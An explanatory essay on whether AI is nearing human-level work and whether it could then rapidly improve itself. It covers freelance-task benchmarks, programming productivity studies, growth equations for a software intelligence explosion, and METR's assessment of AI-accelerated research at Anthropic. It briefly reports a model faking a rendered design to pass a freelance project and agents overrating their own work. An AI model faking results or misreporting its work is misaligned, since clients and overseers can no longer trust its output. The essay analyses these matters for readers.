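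Unlike on METR's software tasks, models' success on the index doesn't depend on how long a project takes a person. Models finish in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a professional hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A model's time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects it can complete.

The professionals score 100% because the index includes only projects that they completed successfully. Another freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail, so an AI could match a typical professional with a score well below 100%. Fable 5.2 already has a wider range than almost any individual, since hardly anyone could complete two-fifths of a set of projects that range from architecture to music to game programming. But a client hires a specialist for each project, and Fable 5.2 still falls short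 of the specialist on most projects.

### How much more programmers produce

The index tests AI working alone, but in most paid work a person is still in charge. The best data on how much AI helps comes from programming, because programming tools record nearly everything developers do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before adding them to the shared program. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

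The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise.

To estimate how much of the doubling was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, and adjusted for the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 (up 40%) after adopting AI, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22 (up 10%), the estimated effect of AI is 1.4/1.1, an increase of about 27%. By this method, AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the comparison cannot show whether AI caused it. In total, AI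 therefore multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may simply use AI more. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it had no limit on spending for AI tools and a lot of recently written code. In code written before 2022, the gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. He and his colleagues note that this fits an earlier trial in which experienced developers working on mature open-source programs were 19% slower with AI.

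The steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that quality stayed the same. The number of pull requests grew faster than the number of people available to check them. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. With less review, some faults may go unnoticed for longer. The revert rate also doesn't measure whether code that works today will be hard to change in three years.

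### From code to finished software

More code is useful only if it becomes software that people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the estimated output of developers who used every type of tool, including agents that work unattended.

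| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of software | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which code C and human effort H matter equally, this gives

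Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output and all three quantities start at 1. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%, because the human effort would hold everything else back. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the ceiling exists whatever the weights are, as long as human effort is fixed and necessary. If AI also took over the reviewing, the ceiling would rise.

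Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may need longer to find users, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study covers far more developers than He and colleagues' single company, but it misses software that firms write for their own use. It is also not a randomised experiment, although the researchers checked that users and their matches had been following similar trends beforehand. Counting releases also ignores their size, and a developer with AI might put more into each one. Both studies measure people and AI together, so even a doubling of output would not show that AI could do the work without the developers.

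### Physical work

None of this evidence concerns physical work, which both of AI Impacts' definitions of human-level AI include. Progress on physical work is faster in simulation than in homes and factories. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A general model can evidently learn a good deal about controlling robots. But simulated robots don't wear out, simulated cloth behaves only roughly like real cloth, and real robots still fold laundry slowly.

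Driverless cars are better evidence, because they do a real physical job among the public. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and criticises resistance to them. That comparison applies only to the places and conditions in which the cars operate, whereas a person with a licence can drive almost anywhere.

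A driverless car is also a narrow system. After more than fifteen years of work, Waymo's cars drive well but cannot load a suitcase. If every physical job needed that much separate work, full automation of labour would be very far away. The rise on RoboDojo Sim came from a general model, which suggests that robots may not need a new project for every job. Good results from real robots working with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar rooms would be much stronger evidence.

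### Learning on the job

The Remote Labor Index can't test how well a system learns on the job, because each project is self-contained and comes with all the necessary files. No comparable test measures an AI system's work over six months in one job.

A study by He and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and most of the eventual gain came later, as they used it more. Part of this later gain may not be real, because developers who produce more also accumulate more use. If it is real, people probably did much of the learning, by finding out which tasks to hand over to AI and how to describe them. The company also rebuilt its review process around AI. The models did improve during the study, but through new releases. Surprisingly, AI users did not gain measurably more than non-users after any of the three major releases, although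 few non-users were left by then to compare them with.

The small gain in older code is consistent with a weakness in this kind of learning. Long-serving staff know why somebody wrote a strange piece of code ten years ago, and much of that knowledge is not in any file a model can read. However, the company's older programs also used older technology, which may explain the small gain instead.

### Knowing what one does not know

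A good employee who doesn't know something says so, and an AI system that does the same is much easier to use.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses wrongly on 24 of the remaining 40 and declines to answer the rest, so 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on only two, so 3% of its answers are wrong. They know the same amount, but a user has to check the first model's answers far more carefully. Watson's developers faced the same problem in deciding when it should buzz in.

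It is easier for a model to decline a short factual question than a job that goes wrong halfway through. The Center for AI Safety found that agents doing freelance projects tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so it added a second agent to criticise that work. If a model completes 41% of projects but cannot tell which ones, the client has to inspect all of them.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

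Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results, such as writing a proof in Lean, and open-ended ones. Deciding which research question deserves a year of work is open-ended because even experts may disagree about the answer for years. As evidence of this chasm, Kapoor and colleagues cite their own trial of AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

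The freelance projects fall between tasks a machine can mark and fully open-ended work. No program can reliably mark a bathroom design, but the client has already written down what to build. Models do much worse on these projects than on mathematics, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, while its score on a test of computer use, which is easier to check, rose only from 83.5% to 89.3%. The computer-use test had little room left for improvement, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but they do show that progress is not confined to tasks a machine can mark. There is no score that could show whether AI is catching up on the most open-ended work, such as choosing goals or running a department.

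Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how fast AI changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. They want researchers to look for such ways instead of accepting the delay. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

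The programming studies support Kapoor and colleagues on this point. The company that He and colleagues studied had enthusiastic managers and unlimited AI budgets, but it still needed ten months to double its pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the extra code was never released. But slow effects are compatible with very capable AI, so someone could accept everything Kapoor and colleagues say about organisations and still expect a laboratory to build human-level AI in 2028.

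### The case that the gap will close soon

People who expect AI to master open-ended work soon can point to the Remote Labor Index, where the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 41% roughly a year later. That is a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best score would pass 90% in the second half of 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from a few results, and some of the growth came from bigger budgets and better harnesses, which cannot keep improving at that rate. The remaining projects may also be harder in ways that the completed ones were not. Even so, people who took the 2.5% score as a sign that AI was decades away from doing such work have had to reconsider.

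Mazeika and colleagues also argue that an AI that could do all present remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. Electronic calculators, by contrast, replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the other work those people moved to. If the argument is right, progress on freelance projects would carry over to work that the index leaves out. However, the condition about training may not hold, because developers now know what the index contains and can train their systems on similar projects.

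One reply to the claim that people will remain the bottleneck is that AI can take over the work that causes it. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies hold a strong form of this view and expect superhuman AI to remove such obstacles. The company in He and colleagues' study did something similar on a small scale. When its staff could not keep up with code review, it handed much of the work to AI, and the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

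Whether that solves the problem depends on how accurate the automated reviewers are. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human reviewers' verdicts on older models. It then passed far too many projects from two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models well but often could not operate the professional software needed to find the faults. To notice that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture, for example, a reviewer had to open the 3D model and look at it from several sides.

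## The argument that human-level AI would soon lead to superhuman AI

People who expect superhuman AI to come soon after human-level AI usually argue that AI able to do all human work could also do AI research. It could then build better AI, which would do the research better still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Economists and AI researchers have since expressed the argument as an equation in which whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on one number, and they have tried to measure that number.

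### From Good to Bostrom

Good (1962) imagined a machine as intelligent as "the baby Newton", which people would educate, teach about its own construction and ask to design a larger and more economical machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

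Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superhuman, so it doesn't address how long it would take to get from human-level to superhuman AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, they can surely build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, hardware would stop improving and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

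The philosopher David Chalmers separated the steps, so that an opponent has to say which one is wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
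2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers makes every step conditional on there being no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention, and he considers the last two the most likely obstacles. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claims are weaker than most claims about an intelligence explosion.

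For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it too. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. A more accurate simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent than the brain itself. Machine learning is easier to extend, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Results from language models have so far supported Chalmers on this point, although training on human text has some of the same drawback as simulating a brain, and developers rely on reinforcement learning to overcome it.

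The third premise matters most. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, AI will be more than 100 times as intelligent after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, AI will never be more than about 21% more intelligent than at the start. Every machine in the second case is better than its designer, yet there is no explosion. Good's reasoning is therefore not enough by itself, because an explosion also depends on the size of each gain.

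Even the first series need not be fast. If each generation took two years, 49 generations would take 98 years, and if each took three months, they would take about 12 years. To conclude that this would happen "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI would run on much faster hardware than the brain. He quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete.

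Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), reduced the question to a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives his three scenarios for the move from human-level AI to superintelligence: a slow one over decades or centuries, a moderate one over months or years, and a fast one over minutes to days. The rate of improvement is optimisation power (the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to do so). A participant in the group's discussion found the case for a fast transition weak because the main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as spare hardware that better software could suddenly use, are gains that can happen only once. The case therefore has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation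 power. But if recalcitrance doubles too, doubling optimisation power leaves the rate unchanged, so a prediction needs some account of how quickly each rises as AI improves.

### A growth equation

One such account comes from economics, where Charles Jones used an equation of this form in 1995 to describe technology as a whole. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do with it, and let R be research effort. Then

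(dS/dt)/S = R^a × S^(−b).

The left side is the growth rate of S. The number a measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number b measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

As long as people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers. If the units are chosen so that R = S, the equation becomes

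(dS/dt)/S = S^(a − b).

Each doubling of S now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long. Doublings get shorter if a is greater than b, or equivalently if r = a/b is greater than 1. The table shows what happens if b is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
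| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| First ten doublings together (about 1,000-fold) | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |
| All doublings together | 93 months | No end | No end |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. The doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 12/(1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months, so S becomes infinite in under eight years. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. The difference is hard to see early on, since the first three doublings take 32 months at r = 1.2 and 42 months at r = 0.8.

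The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, but how sharply it speeds up depends on the individual values of a and b. Economists usually assume that a is at most 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.83, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the series ends after 110 months instead of 93.

The length of the first doubling can matter as much as r. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and guesses that fully automating AI research might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took a month and r were only 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year, even as progress slowed. Someone could therefore reject an intelligence explosion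 and still expect superhuman AI soon after human-level AI.

That guess depends on how many artificial researchers there would be at the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. But expert-level AI might cost far more. Forethought notes that if the first such AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the leading companies already employ thousands of researchers.

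### Why the infinite result is not a forecast

In the example with r = 1.2, the hundredth doubling would take about 35 seconds, by which time software would be about 10^30 times as efficient as at the start. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models believes this would happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he compares the infinite result to a singularity in physics, from which physicists learn that a model must break down before that point and that something they left out must take over. A formula can still be useful up to the point where it breaks down, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish very well until they begin to run out of food.

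The equation leaves out generation time, the time AI needs to build a better system and put it to work. Ord proves that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, a year has room for at most twelve improvements, and their total is finite however large each one is. Large training runs can take three months or more today, according to Chan and colleagues. In the example, the eleventh doubling is the first to take as little as three months, and by then software is already 1,000 times as efficient. A minimum generation time would therefore rule out the infinite result, but not an enormous change beforehand.

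The date at which growth becomes infinite also depends partly on the choice of formula. Economists use powers of S for convenience, and with powers, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord gives the formula dS/dt = S log S, under which S grows much faster than exponentially but is finite at every date. If S starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

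### Estimates of r

Before AI takes over the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles three times while cumulative effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, and Forethought reports the exact values for the middle four.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What improved |
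|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Playing strength, converted into computing time saved |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of solving programs |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of practice needed |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | Efficiency of solving programs |
| The US economy | 0.25–0.32 | Productivity |

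The best data are for Stockfish, whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate is only slightly more than one standard error (0.15) from the threshold of 1. For each of the other four kinds of software, Epoch AI had just one average rate of improvement, and it measured effort by how many people had written relevant papers. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

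Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because of the quality of its data. Forethought gives more weight to image recognition because it is closer to the systems that might automate AI research. Neither is a good match for the equation, which uses the computing power required to run AI, while the image recognition figures measure the computing power required to train it.

Forethought then adjusts the estimates by judgement. It first raises them to a range of about 1 to 4, because they omit new abilities and improvements made after the main training. It then lowers them to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year. Each adjustment is larger than the difference between most of the original estimates and 1.

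Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper with Chan, so its agreement with Forethought is not independent support.

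*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges lie on both sides of 1, and the paper warns that the data on research effort and its results are very imperfect. In a discussion titled *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader made a similar complaint about another forecast. Half the inputs to one of that forecast's estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and the reader worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence. On present data, r could plausibly be 0.8 or 1.2, and the first ten doublings in the worked example take three and a half times as long at 0.8 as at 1.2.

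### Limits and harder ideas

Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet think that fundamental limits or diminishing returns would prevent an explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, farming and drug development have all had diminishing returns, needing more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. But the equation already includes this effect in b, and growth can still speed up if the artificial workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

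A better version of the objection is that r will not stay constant. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because fixed hardware limits what software can do. It sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human level, since people are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. Chalmers likewise thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum possible intelligence. These are good reasons to think that much better AI is possible, but they give little indication of how quickly r would fall on the way there.

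### Experiments need computers

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. If past progress came mostly from having more computers for those experiments, adding artificial researchers would help much less than the estimates of r suggest.

Suppose that in one year software improves 3.5-fold, while research labour grows 1.6-fold and the compute for experiments grows fourfold. That is 1.8 doublings of software, 0.68 of labour and 2 of compute. If labour caused all the improvement, r is 1.8/0.68, or about 2.7. If labour and compute have equal weight, research effort rose by the average of 0.68 and 2, which is 1.34 doublings, and software gained about 1.35 doublings for each doubling of effort. With compute fixed, though, doubling the artificial workforce raises effort by only half a doubling, so the relevant r is about 0.7. The same data can therefore imply an explosion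 or a slowdown, depending on how much of the improvement is attributed to compute.

The bottleneck could also put a fixed limit on research effort. In Demirer and colleagues' formula for code and human effort, increasing one input without limit while the other stays fixed raises output by at most 26%. If thinking and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other, an unlimited supply of artificial researchers could raise research effort by only 26% without more experiments.

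Forethought replies that better software lets each experiment use less compute, so the same computers can run more of them. Artificial researchers could also find errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But some methods work only at large scale, and researchers may have made easy discoveries each time bigger computers arrived, whereas with fixed hardware they would have no new scale to explore.

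If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has enough data to settle the question. A growing supply of chips would ease the problem, but progress would then depend partly on how fast people can build factories and power stations.

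### Training, trials and tasks left to people

Long training runs are an obstacle even if computers are plentiful. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make a run a third as long and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing. They could also keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues accept both methods but say it is unclear how far either can go.

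The objection is stronger for abilities that AI can learn only from the physical world, where feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive than in programming. An explosion in software could therefore produce AI that is superhuman at mathematics, programming and AI research well before it is superhuman at surgery. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it still took time to run experiments, obtain special materials and meet regulations. These constraints would delay the effects of superhuman AI more than its arrival.

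The equation with R = S also applies only when AI does all the research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their present speed, research would go ten times as fast, and further improvements in AI would make no difference until it took over some of the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others, covering both software and hardware, in which an explosion is possible if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. There are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

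### More researchers or better ones

In the growth equation, S measures how much research a computer can do, so doubling S gives twice as many artificial researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Vinge distinguished a mind that runs faster from one that is better, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. By contrast, a million copies of an expert researcher would probably invent better methods as well as more efficient ones. Ord therefore considers the equation something of a lower bound, but nobody has a good equation for the growth of intelligence itself.

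One difficulty with Good's argument is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. The argument seems to require placing machines, people and their successors on one scale, and the uneven abilities of today's AI are hard to place that way. Chalmers gives a version that doesn't need such a scale. It requires only an ability G that helps in building systems with more G, and another ability H that people care about and that increases with G. For example, G might be programming and H scientific reasoning.

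This version answers the objection for G, but the link between G and H becomes a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Programming and scientific reasoning probably overlap a good deal, but we can't predict from an AI's programming skill how well it would run a hospital. Chalmers replies that G need not directly improve H, as long as it improves the ability to build systems with H. For example, a brilliant AI programmer with no sense of touch could still design the software for a better robot. It would presumably need data from real robots, though, which brings back the problem of slow trials.

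### Hanson's and Thorstad's doubts

Hanson argued against the idea of a sudden explosion by pointing out that feedback between tools already existed. He did so in a 2008 debate that he, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected in a book. The book opens with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which plans to take over much of the economy by using its tools to make better tools. Hanson compares UberTool with the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who actually tried to use computers to improve the work of improving computers. Engelbart's laboratory produced the computer mouse, among other inventions, but most of the benefit went to the rest of the world.

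Chan and colleagues agree that earlier technologies had such loops, and note that better chips run better programs for designing chips. They think AI may be different because it could take over a growing share of all the work of building the next generation, whereas a chip-design program helps with a few steps. Hanson's doubts also concern one project leaving everyone else behind. If a dozen companies improved their AI together and copied one another's ideas, none would take over the world economy, but superhuman AI could still arrive soon after human-level AI.

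In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers the growth this requires implausible and argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not defended it well enough.

Chess supports some of this scepticism. Each doubling of hardware added 30 to 60 Elo points to a program's rating. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in efficiency might add only 300 to 600 points, so exponential growth in efficiency looks like slow, steady progress on the Elo scale. But even a 400-point lead is more than enough to dominate a game. Chalmers concedes that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one. Describing an AI as "orders of magnitude more intelligent" therefore means little without specifying the scale.

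Most work on r came after Thorstad's paper and replaces an assumption about growth with a measurement, though a poor one. Superhuman AI also requires much less than Thorstad's target. Human-level AI might need only a few more years of ordinary progress to beat the best people at virtually all tasks, particularly if the gap between average and outstanding people is small.

### Fast progress before and after human-level AI

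Rapid progress before human-level AI does not show that progress will speed up afterwards. Until AI does the research, effort grows because companies hire people and buy computers. If effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software in the long run grows r times as fast as effort. Software would therefore double every 12.5 months if r is 0.8 and effort doubles every 10 months, or if r is 1.2 and effort doubles every 15 months. Software progress looks the same in both cases until AI supplies all the effort, when doublings get longer in the first case and shorter in the second.

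A steady exponential trend, such as METR's time horizons, is therefore consistent with an intelligence explosion happening or not happening. Rapid improvement in a single system doesn't settle the question either. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go in three days by playing against itself, but people had designed it, and it did not design a successor. Slow progress before human-level AI would not rule out an explosion, because AI cannot replace researchers until it can do their work.

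The acceleration may also start before human-level AI, since AI could automate AI research before it can do physical work such as plumbing. If r were above 1, much of the acceleration could be over by the time a machine could do every human task, and an observer who began measuring at that point would miss it.

Past returns to human research are still relevant. A participant in the discussion *Evidence that would update me towards a software only fast* accepts that AI may eventually work so differently from people that human data become useless, but expects the first AI researchers to resemble a large human workforce, partly because people would still manage them. If a large increase in human effort brings too little progress to sustain the loop, the loop is less likely to start. AI companies hold most of the missing figures. Chan and colleagues say that estimating r well requires knowing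 how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and the computers that run AI researchers. They want governments to consider making companies report the main indicators.

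## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In autumn 2026, Anthropic showed METR, an outside group, some of the figures needed to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. But Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work, and AI systems have mostly failed at doing research without people. Some forecasters nevertheless took METR's result as a strong sign that superhuman AI could arrive in 2027.

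### METR's study of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly for data analysis.

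The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index devised by Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), which replots METR's graph, reports that AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, and Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its old pace.

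| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose one model gets 90% on a test and its successor gets 95%. The improvement is small if the remaining questions are only slightly harder than the others, and large if they are much harder. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

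METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case a return to normal progress would look like a speed-up.

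*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview in spring 2026, with no lasting change of pace. The later unreleased models make this unlikely. But dprkay found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In that case, part of the past year's gain came from the jump and would not recur.

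### What caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. METR calls this a very uncertain guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

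Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. The study also redacts one researcher's favourite explanation, describing it only as a factor other than AI. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

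Anthropic had mixed incentives because it was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast, while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In August, the company published a document saying that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the document implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

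A change in training methods, rather than help from AI, could explain why Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's public index began to rise faster in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance for that speed-up, since AI agents were still poor programmers. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

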